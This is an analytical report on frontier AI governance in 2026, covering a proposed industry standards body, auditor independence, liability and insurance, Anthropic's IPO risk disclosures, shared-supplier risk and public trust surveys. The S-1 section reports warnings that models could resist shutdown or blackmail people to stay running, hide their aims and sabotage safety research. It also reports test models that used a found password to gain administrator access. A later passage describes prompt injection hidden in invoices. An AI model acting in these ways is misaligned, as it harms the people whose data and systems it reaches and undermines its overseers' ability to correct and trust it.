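On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

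李 (2026) reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the planned SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would share that work with CAISI.

The companies are modelling SAFA on FINRA, the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that they first wanted federal oversight. SAFA would have less power over its members than FINRA has, because a company could leave if SAFA criticised it. Brokers who deal with the public must by law join FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. The federal securities regulator approves FINRA's rules.

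According to 李, the White House drafted an order for a joint public-private body but dropped the idea after Zuckerberg and Huang objected in public. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

A body run by the developers could still be useful. The developers know more about frontier models than most officials do and could start before Congress acts, and customers could compare companies that passed the same tests. But the companies would be writing the standard for their own audits. The planners expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of evaluations, although SAFA could cover them later. Some people in the industry fear that the standards would make it harder for smaller companies to compete.

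Competition law is another obstacle. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for exemptions from it while lobbying for new regulation, and compared this to "moat digging". Crowell & Moring warn that even the regular standards meetings the accord calls for may create legal risk, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development.

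The choice of people will show how independent SAFA is meant to be. 李 reports that the people under discussion for scientific adviser included METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on the list. Both are well qualified, but Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Barnes would be advising a body that might accredit her own organisation. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) asked who would choose the watchdogs. At SAFA, the companies that would be watched are so far making that choice.

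### Lessons from Enron

Financial auditors had the same problems with independence. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after using outside partnerships to hide its debts.

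The fees Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, were well under 1% of Andersen's revenue. An evaluator whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would lose 20% of its revenue if one left. Congress responded to the Enron scandal with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which changed how listed companies deal with their auditors.

| | Audits of US listed companies after 2002 | Outside reviews of frontier AI in 2026 |
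|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company, but it cannot buy most kinds of consulting from its auditor | Often the company, with no general ban on other work |
| Who selects? | Independent directors | Usually the company; at Anthropic, the Trust must approve reviewers of risk reports |
| Who may publish? | The auditor's opinion goes in the annual report | Depends on the contract, except where the EU Code applies |
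| Who checks the auditor? | A public board that inspects audit firms | Nobody in most cases |

A developer could adopt several of these rules right away. Its independent directors could choose the evaluator and set the fee, and it could refuse to hire anyone who had helped design its safeguards. METR has gone further, saying it does not accept payment for its evaluations, although developers have given it free access and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the fear of losing a fee but not of losing access, and charitable donors may not be able to fund enough evaluators for every developer.

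A levy would address both fears. Each developer would pay into a common fund according to how much computing power it uses, and a public body would assign the evaluators. An evaluator who criticised a developer would still have work the next year. However, developers would have less choice and might be assigned a team that knows little about their systems. Making every developer pay would probably require a law.

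Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins and independent checks on the quality of each assessment. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers from stricter rules on who can do them, but the Enron scandal still supports much of her case. She also warns that a customer may take a favourable but narrow report as approval of the whole system, which is a good reason to print what the auditor did not examine next to the conclusion.

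Checking the auditors is harder. Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Enron's auditor, Andersen, a clean review at about the time Enron collapsed. Government-backed inspectors are tougher. In their 2023 inspections, the American inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits examined, although the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits. Such a high rate after twenty years of inspections suggests that new AI auditors, whom hardly anyone inspects, will make many mistakes.

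AI auditors lack standards as detailed as those in accounting. Accountants have rules on how to record a lease or a bad debt, so an auditor can tell a company that its figure is wrong. No such rules exist for deciding whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon, so an auditor who disagrees with the developer can rely only on her own judgement.

Financial auditors can check a company's claims with outsiders, for example by asking its bank to confirm how much cash it has. An AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about its unreleased models, so an outside evaluator usually depends on the developer for the model, the logs and the computers to run her tests. The developer may also replace the model before she finishes her report, whereas a financial auditor examines last year's accounts, which don't change during the audit.

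## Liability, insurance and what investors are told

An auditor can show a board that a safeguard is missing, but the board decides whether to pay for it. In most industries, the threat of lawsuits gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, but that reason weakens when the cost of the harm could exceed the company's assets.

### A loss bigger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion a year. The company can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion a year. Its shareholders could lose the value of their shares, but limited liability prevents victims from claiming the shareholders' homes or savings to cover the rest.

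Engineers then propose a safeguard that costs $20 billion a year and halves the risk. It would save society $25 billion a year but the company only $5 billion. A board that thought only about shareholders' money would reject it, even though the benefit to society exceeds the cost. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Victims would probably collect much less than $1 trillion, because most of the company's market value would disappear after the disaster. Anthropic, for example, had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi, and raised about $79 billion more when it listed. But it has committed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all on computing, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports. If Anthropic went bankrupt, victims might have to compete with cloud companies claiming for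 broken contracts.

Some investors, such as pension funds that own shares in thousands of companies, could lose far more from a disaster than their stake in the developer, so they might want the board to buy the safeguard. But that incentive fails in the worst case. As thezvi points out, if Anthropic's AI killed everyone, the company's shares and bonds would perform identically, so investors have no financial reason to price in that outcome.

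### What the law could change

Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult when experts disagree about what that requires. Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm regardless of fault. Payment would be more likely, but the developer still could not pay more than it had, so in the example the safeguard would still save the developer no more than $5 billion a year.

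Compulsory insurance would add an insurer's money to the developer's own. If the developer had to buy $200 billion of cover at a price that matched the risk, it would pay $2 billion a year, or $1 billion with the safeguard. The safeguard would then be worth $6 billion to the developer. Raising that to $20 billion would take $3 trillion of cover, which is more than any insurer could sell.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed charging developers extra damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The developer in the example ignores $40 billion of expected harm a year. If one of its agents broke into another company about once a year, a $40 billion penalty each time would make the developer pay for that harm, and it could afford to. But courts would have to guess how close each break-in came to disaster, and the developer would have a strong incentive to hide the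 evidence to avoid the penalty.

A regulator could require the safeguard. This works even if the developer could never pay for the harm, but the regulator has to know which safeguards are effective. The fines also have to be large enough to deter the developer. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, or roughly $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the year to September. It can also order a model off the market, which would probably cost the developer far more.

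Courts have not settled how existing law applies to catastrophic AI risk. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. The groups will probably struggle to show that they have been injured, because no such catastrophe has happened.

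### What insurers will cover

Many older business policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so a company may have cover that its insurer never meant to sell. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. They added exclusions to ordinary policies and then sold separate cyber insurance. AI coverage is following the same path, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

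Insurance exclusions for AI are already available. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use Verisk's wording, so two companies with otherwise similar policies may have very different cover for AI.

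Specialist policies fill part of the gap. Since April 2025, the start-up Armilla has sold cover through Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs much worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched that July, insures AI agents and audits their safety. The advertised limits on these policies are tens of millions of dollars at most. That could cover the losses if a chatbot gave thousands of customers the wrong refund, but it would cover very little of the damage from an attack on a power grid.

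Developers can buy more cover, but not nearly enough. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the $1 billion in damage that SB 53 uses as a threshold for catastrophic risk. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit.

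The main obstacle to larger policies is that many AI losses could happen at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 companies, and each company has a 1% chance per year of claiming the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will rarely pay more than $130 million. If all 10,000 companies use the same model, and it has a 1% chance per year of failing everywhere, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

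Insurers usually pass some of their largest risks to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. The broker Aon estimates that reinsurers worldwide held roughly $750 billion of capital in late 2025. Even if they spent all of it on one disaster, they could pay only about 15% of the $5 trillion in the example.

### How nuclear power handles the same problem

In the 1950s, American electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without protection from ruinous claims, and insurers could not offer enough cover. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which it has renewed several times.

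| | Nuclear power in the United States | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | $500 million of insurance, compulsory for each large plant | Whatever insurance the developer chose to buy |
| Second payment | A pool to which every reactor's owner contributes after an accident, for about $16 billion in total | No pool |
| Beyond that | Congress decides how to compensate victims | Victims claim against the developer's assets |
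| Permission to operate | A federal licence | No general licence |

The pool gives each nuclear operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. A similar pool for AI might lead careful developers to pressure careless ones, since they would all help pay for an accident.

But the pool also limits what operators owe, so they still have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond $16 billion. The Fukushima accident in 2011 has cost its operator, TEPCO, more than ¥10 trillion (roughly $70 billion) in compensation. Japanese law set no limit on TEPCO's liability but required only ¥120 billion of cover, so the state had to lend TEPCO the money and take control of it.

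AI would be harder to insure through an industry pool than nuclear power is. Regulators know where every reactor is and have decades of accident records, whereas a thief could copy a model's weights and use them anywhere. An AI pool would also have only a few large members, and a disaster could destroy the value of all of them just when they had to pay for it. The pool could pay victims of a medium-sized accident quickly, but it would not remove the need for safety rules.

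### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes many of these problems. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports its warnings that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models could resist shutdown or use blackmail to stay in operation.

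Anthropic is unusually direct about depending on its own models, which write much of its code and do some of its safety research. Misaligned models could undermine that research or introduce flaws into their successors, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also warns that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at hiding their aims.

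International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that Anthropic's monitoring does not cover every use of its models, and that models that grade other models have misbehaved. A good test result may therefore overstate how safe a model is. The filing also gives new details of the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. An outside testing partner had mistakenly left four models connected to the internet, and they worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. One used a password it found to gain administrator access and reach someone's personal information.

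On insurance, Anthropic says that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic incident.

When SpaceX listed in June, risk factors took up 38 of its filing's 277 pages, or 14%, compared with 28% of Anthropic's filing. Length is weak evidence of candour, since lawyers can add pages of routine warnings. The risks a company names are better evidence. Reuters, cited by Hindustan Times, observed that few, if any, earlier companies had suggested their product could lead to human extinction. SpaceX presumably had not, although it also sells a frontier model, through xAI.

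Critics still find Anthropic's account too narrow or too mild. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, argues that the filing treats harm to the public only as a possible cost to the company. He wants a separate public risk statement covering, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. thezvi argues that the filing treats misalignment as an ordinary technical problem and plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

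### What a warning does in law

American law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks to its business. Buyers can sue if the prospectus contains a serious falsehood or omission, but their case is much weaker if it clearly warned of what later went wrong. The securities regulator does not guarantee a prospectus, and Anthropic notes on the cover page of its prospectus that the regulator has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

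For example, NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning that someone could inadvertently disable a safeguard. If that happened after the listing and the share price fell, the warning would help Anthropic defend itself. But it could mislead buyers if someone had already disabled a safeguard and managers had hidden it, because it would present a known failure as only a possibility.

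The warning does not oblige Anthropic to fix anything. A company that discloses gaps in its monitoring has informed its investors even if it leaves the gaps open. Anthropic's risk framework is more binding, because SB 53 requires the company to follow it.

Unlike shareholders, people harmed by a model never agreed to the risk, so the prospectus does not take away their right to sue. It could also help them prove that Anthropic foresaw the danger. Anthropic tells investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A company that expects this might warn people less, so courts should be careful not to penalise companies that disclose risks more heavily than those that don't.

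### Does a stock market listing help?

A listing gives outsiders more information about a company and more ways to challenge it. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) describes how regulators can ask for fuller explanations of a company's risks and contracts. Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank through five confidential amendments and its first public filing, then filled it in on 2 November. Whether or not the regulator asked for the change, buyers learned about the $895.4 billion in commitments before they bought. Anthropic also disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated research.

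Those commitments are also the best argument that investors will press Anthropic to release models quickly. They equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Customers pay largely by usage, while many of Anthropic's computing costs are fixed, so a pause would reduce its income but not those costs. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive usage and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases comes with staying at the frontier.

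Anthropic would owe this money even if it had stayed private. A listing adds a share price that people watch every day and results that analysts judge every quarter. In a 2017 study of American companies, Caskey and Ozel found that injury rates were 5–15% higher at those that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts than at others. Workplace injuries differ from AI disasters, but the finding suggests that managers under pressure to reach a target may cut back on safety without announcing it.

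Anthropic's founders have more protection than most managers because they control 50.1% of general shareholder votes. The $79 billion from the share sale also makes delaying a model easier to afford. But employees who own shares may now see the price fall each time the company postpones one. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026, citing safety concerns.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, above the offer price of $83. They closed at just over $97, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its models safe and would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

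Eleven days later, news broke that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. This is some evidence that a newly listed company can put safety ahead of sales, but it is too early to judge the effect of the listing. Anthropic had just raised a record sum and had not yet reported a quarter's results as a listed company. Delaying a release would be much harder after two disappointing quarters, with customers leaving for a rival's model.

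## Managing dependence on models the company did not build

A hospital that buys access to a frontier model has no say in how the developer trains, tests or releases it. The hospital can decide only where to use the model, what the model can access and what staff will do if it fails. Banks, utilities and software companies are in the same position, and many of these organizations will choose the same supplier even if each chooses carefully.

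### How separate purchases create a shared risk

The risk of depending on another company's model is systemic in the financial sense, and it also keeps insurers from selling larger AI policies. If 20 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure, there will be on average 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 failures a year, or one every five years. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 companies have one in the same year is 0.01^20, which is practically zero.

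If all 20 rely on one model with the same 1% annual chance of failing, the expected number of failures is still 0.2 a year, but all 20 fail together, once in a hundred years on average.

| | 20 independent systems | One shared model | Four models, five companies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected company failures per year | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that any company fails in a year | 18% | 1% | 4% |
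| Chance that all 20 fail in the same year | 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

Each company's own risk is 1% in every column, so a risk manager who looks only at her own company has no reason to object to the shared model. It even seems safer, because 99 years in 100 pass without a failure at any company. A shared failure does more harm, though. Ambulances can go to the next hospital if one hospital's systems fail, but not if all 20 fail on the same night.

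Using several models helps less if they share another dependency. If all four models in the last column run on one cloud provider with a 0.5% chance per year of a serious outage, all 20 companies will fail together about once in 200 years. Ordinary software failed this way in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day.

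Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A company that uses a second model to check the first will therefore miss more errors than it would if their errors were independent.

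Shared models can cause harm even when nothing breaks. Suppose 20 lenders use the same model, and after a bad month for restaurants, all of them stop lending to restaurants based on its output. That may be prudent for one lender, but when all 20 do it, restaurants that would have survived go out of business, and the losses seem to confirm the decision. No lender switches to its fallback plan, because every system is working as designed. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

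Agents give attackers another route. An agent that pays invoices might be able to read email, change a supplier's bank details and send money. An attacker who finds a malicious instruction the agent will follow can hide it in invoices to every company that uses the agent.

### What a deployer can do

Suppliers rarely publish the terms they negotiate with large customers, so the last column of this table is partly a judgement.

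| Task | Main cost | What a small customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| List critical uses | Staff time, repeated whenever software changes | Most of it, if suppliers reveal which models their products contain |
| Limit what agents may do | Slower work and more approvals | All of it |
| Test fallback plans | Overtime, and keeping staff who can do the work by hand | All of it, though spare staff are a bigger burden |
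| Obtain notice and audit rights | Lawyers, auditors and perhaps a higher price | Usually accept standard terms, with no audit of its own |
| Prepare to switch supplier | Building and testing a second system | Switch, but probably not negotiate guaranteed capacity |
| Report to the board | A few days' work each quarter | All of it |

A company's list of the AI models it uses has to include those inside other products. A utility may count 12 AI tools and not realise that last month's update to its customer service software added another. In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, published a draft guide for financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). It describes large banks that check suppliers' release notes for AI features nobody has approved.

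For each use of an outside model, the company should record the model, the cloud provider, the systems the model can reach and how long the company could manage without it. A hospital can go a month without a model that drafts newsletters, but it might manage only 20 minutes without one that sorts emergency scans, so it should spend most of its testing and backup money on the scan model.

### Limiting agents and practising without them

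The FSB recommends "least privilege", giving an agent only the access its task requires. The invoice agent could read bills and prepare payments but would have no access to payroll. A person would approve every change of bank details and any payment above $10,000. If an attacker fooled the agent, the company would lose some small payments rather than its whole bank balance.

Human approval stops working if there are too many requests. A clerk who spends three minutes on each request needs two hours a day to review 40. If she gets 400, she will probably click "approve" without reading them. The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October, asks firms to set risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

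The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents do not reason like humans. This change was sensible because a manager has much less basis for guessing what an agent would never do than what a careful employee would never do. The FSB also notes, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. The company should therefore review an agent's permissions each time it connects the agent to another system.

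To test a fallback plan, the company has to turn the model off. A hospital could turn off its scan-sorting model for one quiet morning, with extra radiologists on duty, and measure how long urgent patients wait. It might also discover problems it could not have found by reading the plan, such as that everyone who knew the old procedure has left.

Falling back on manual work protects a company against the failure of any model or AI supplier, but only if staff keep practising, which uses up some of the savings that justified buying the model. A backup model is cheaper to run, but it may share a cloud provider with the main one and fail with it.

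To recover from a serious cyberattack, a company needs a way to restore its critical systems as well as a backup model. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bankers in August and stressed the ability to restore such systems from "bare metal", or rebuild them on empty machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*.

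### Getting information from suppliers

A deployer needs to know when a supplier changes or retires a model, and when a security incident might affect the supplier's customers. The incident reports required by California and New York go to officials, so the deployer needs its own right to notice in the contract. A right to audit lets it check what the supplier tells it.

A large bank can bargain for these rights because its business is worth a lot to the supplier. A clinic with 30 staff probably accepts standard terms online. Customers can share the cost of one auditor, an arrangement the FSB calls a pooled audit, but the supplier still has to give the auditor access.

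Law can give small customers rights they could not negotiate. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms' contracts for critical technology services to include rights of inspection and audit. A small bank in Portugal therefore has a stronger position than a clinic of the same size, which the act does not cover.

The FSB suggests other ways for customers to manage risk when they cannot get enough information from a supplier. They can test the product more before using it, begin with low-risk work, supervise it more closely or ask the supplier to cover certain losses. If none of these brings the risk within a customer's limits, the customer may have to do without the product. A supplier's promise to cover losses is worth more now that some insurers exclude AI, but it cannot restore a hospital's service if the product fails.

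For a small customer, the most useful check for the effort is probably its own set of test cases. A clinic could keep 300 old, anonymised referrals with known correct answers and run them through the model after every update. The clinic needs no permission from the supplier to do this, and the test catches changes in how the model handles the clinic's own kind of work. System cards are less useful here because they may describe a model's abilities without explaining how a particular customer can use it safely.

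Some companies don't do even the basic checks. In October 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and work with firms. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, some firms had relied on suppliers' assurances without testing them. These examples are better evidence of real practice than a survey in which managers rate themselves, but the FCA does not say how common each problem is.

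### Deciding when to switch

One firm in the FCA's examples had to redesign its product when the supplier retired the underlying model. Another had designed its service to avoid depending on a single provider. The second approach costs more every year and is not always worthwhile for the company.

A hypothetical software company could keep a second model supplier ready for $300,000 a year, which would let it switch in one day instead of ten if it lost its main supplier. Each lost day costs the company $2 million, so the backup would save $18 million if that happened. With a 1% chance per year of losing the main supplier, the expected saving is $180,000 a year. This is less than the backup costs, so the company sensibly declines.

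Now suppose 20 companies do the same calculation about the same supplier. If the supplier fails, their customers cannot switch to a competitor, so they lose another $30 million per company. Counting the customer losses it would prevent, preparation at each company is worth $480,000 a year, well above its cost. But most of that benefit would go to customers, so all 20 companies still decline to prepare. This is the main argument for letting a regulator require backups for critical services.

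Even companies that have arranged a second supplier could be unable to switch to it right away. If all 20 have chosen the same one and try to switch on the same morning, that supplier may not have enough computing power. A large bank might pay for reserved capacity, while a small customer would have to wait.

The company should decide in advance what will make it switch models. Reasonable triggers include an outage longer than the critical use can tolerate, a predetermined rise in errors on the company's own tests, a retirement notice, or a serious incident that the supplier hid. Governments can also cut off a model. The law firm A&O Shearman notes in *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026) that the United States recently imposed ad hoc restrictions on certain advanced models. Switching after every minor fault would probably cause more failures than it prevented, because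 a new model will make unfamiliar mistakes.

### What boards are told

A useful board report could fit on two pages. It would name the critical uses, show which of them share a model or cloud provider, and give the longest period the company has actually worked without each one. It would also list incidents and any exceptions managers had made to the limits on agents. Directors could then see if eight of ten critical uses depended on one supplier, which they might miss if they reviewed each purchase separately.

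Large American companies now disclose much more about AI than they did two years ago. The Conference Board, a business research group with corporate members, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The accounting firm EY examined the 2025 filings of 80 Fortune 100 companies. It found that 48% mentioned AI risk as part of the board's oversight, up from 16% a year earlier, and that 40% had assigned AI to a board committee, up from 11%.

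These figures come from company documents, so they are solid evidence of what companies disclose but weaker evidence of what directors do. A committee can have AI in its charter without ever asking to see a fallback test. Both counts also predate the incidents of 2026.

Surveys by advisers are less reliable. KPMG surveyed more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries, and 11% of their organisations reported measurable results from AI at scale. Of those organisations, over 80% said they had the governance to manage AI risk at scale, including board coverage. A&O Shearman presents this as a sign that good governance sets successful companies apart. But the leaders were describing their own companies, and success may have come first, since a profitable company can more easily afford a governance team. Both firms also sell advice on governing AI.

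### Warnings from supervisors

In a 2024 survey of 118 financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, in large part because they used models from outside suppliers. The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that the top three cloud providers account for 73% of AI infrastructure across financial firms. That figure seems to come from the same survey, where the top three received 73% of firms' mentions of cloud providers, which doesn't measure how much computing each supplied. The top three model providers received 44% of mentions, which suggests that firms used a wider range of suppliers for models than for cloud services.

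In April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still judged that financial firms had not adopted AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but it asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. The Bank soon became more concerned, mainly because of what attackers could do with frontier models. In May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury called these models a growing and material threat to firms' cyber resilience, according to FinTech Global's *UK regulators warn firms on AI-driven cyber risks* (2026). By July, the Bank saw "a significant increase in the risks to financial stability", as quoted in AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*.

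In his August letter, Bailey called cyber risk from frontier AI the most immediate concern for financial stability and warned that an incident at a shared supplier could hit many firms at once, according to InfoCom's *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026). A bank that uses no AI is still exposed if an attacker uses a frontier model against its cloud provider.

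On 26 November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that advances in agents and open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) were linking firms more closely through shared technologies and providers. The Bank also cited recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to rely on one provider of critical software, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Milliken and Seers).

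Supervisors have mostly responded by asking each firm to manage its own exposure. The FCA plans no new AI rules. The FSB offers its practices as options to choose from, and the law firm Orrick (2026) points out that the FSB did not develop its June draft to address frontier-model risks. A bank can avoid relying on a single supplier, but it cannot see whether other banks rely on the same backup. A supervisor could find out by collecting every bank's list of suppliers. The EU has gone furthest towards this. In November 2025, it placed 19 technology suppliers under direct oversight by financial supervisors. The 19 include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that only develops AI models.

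Most published evidence on how banks have responded describes groups of banks rather than individual ones. The FSB reports that some international banks now put outside models through the same checks as their own and have updated their contracts to cover cybersecurity and notice of changes. It chose these unnamed banks as examples of good practice, so they are probably better than average. The European Central Bank asked euro-area banks for action plans by 31 October, according to ChannelNews' *La stabilité du système financier mondial est menacé par l’IA*, but a plan doesn't show that a bank has fixed anything.

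British banks and authorities also share a library of disaster scenarios for testing, and added AI to it in 2026. In one scenario, an attacker uses AI agents to get past a bank's controls, create fake staff accounts and steal data and money. Bailey has asked firms to prepare for the harder case of many companies or a shared supplier failing at the same time. A bank could test that by adding a simulated outage at its main cloud provider to the fake-accounts scenario, while its competitors all ask the same backup supplier for help.

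## What surveys and experiments show about trust and willingness to use AI

A bookkeeper uses ChatGPT every day to draft letters to clients. The letters are good, but she never gives it bank details because she fears a leak, and she doubts that OpenAI develops AI responsibly. If a pollster asked whether she trusts AI, she could honestly answer yes or no, and OpenAI couldn't tell from either answer whether she would renew her subscription.

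Surveys often merge four things: belief that a product works, belief that it is safe, confidence in the company behind it, and willingness to use it. When companies argue that good governance wins customers, they assume that people's use of a product depends on believing it is safe or on having confidence in the company.

### Four questions behind one word

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries, who answered online between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 65% trusted AI's technical ability, such as giving accurate output, while 52% thought it safe, secure and ethically sound. When asked "How willing are you to trust AI", only 46% said they were willing, yet 66% used it regularly.

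American polls from early 2026 show similar gaps. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people how often they could trust AI-generated information, and AI Directory (2026) summarised the answers.

| What the question measures | Wording, shortened | Result |
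|---|---|---|
| The product works | How much of the time can you trust information generated by AI? (Quinnipiac University) | 21% said most or almost all of the time |
| The product is safe | AI systems are safe, secure and ethically sound (Gillespie and colleagues) | 52% agreed |
| The company deserves confidence | How confident are you that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly? (Gottfried and colleagues) | 59% had little or no confidence |
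| The person uses it | Do you ever use AI chatbots? (Gottfried and colleagues) | 49% did |

A low trust score is not always bad for a company. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans used AI for research, and 49% trusted its information only some of the time. Someone who uses a chatbot to find leads and then checks them should say they trust it only some of the time.

People can use a product daily and still distrust its maker, because finding a product useful is different from trusting the company behind it. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. But 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. A bookkeeper who saves an hour a day with ChatGPT would lose that hour if she gave it up, and her decision would have almost no effect on society.

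Some people also don't choose the product they use. Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June for *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*. Only 28% of those using a paid version of Microsoft's Copilot paid for it themselves. An employer or school paid for the rest, so their use shows little about their trust in Microsoft.

Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried and colleagues report the reasons given by the half of American adults who never use them. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54%, and doubts about accuracy for 45%. None of the five reasons offered in the survey mentioned catastrophic risk or the conduct of AI companies, so the results cannot show how many people avoid chatbots because of either.

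### Where trust and use part

People who trust AI more also tend to use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48, so differences in trust account for about 23% (0.48²) of the variation in use. The correlation does not show whether trust leads people to use AI or whether using it without trouble leads them to trust it.

People in emerging economies were more willing to trust AI than people in advanced economies (57% compared with 39%) and more likely to use it regularly (80% compared with 58%). Part of this gap may reflect who answered the survey. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and region, but 51% of respondents had a university education, a far higher share than in the general population of most of the emerging economies.

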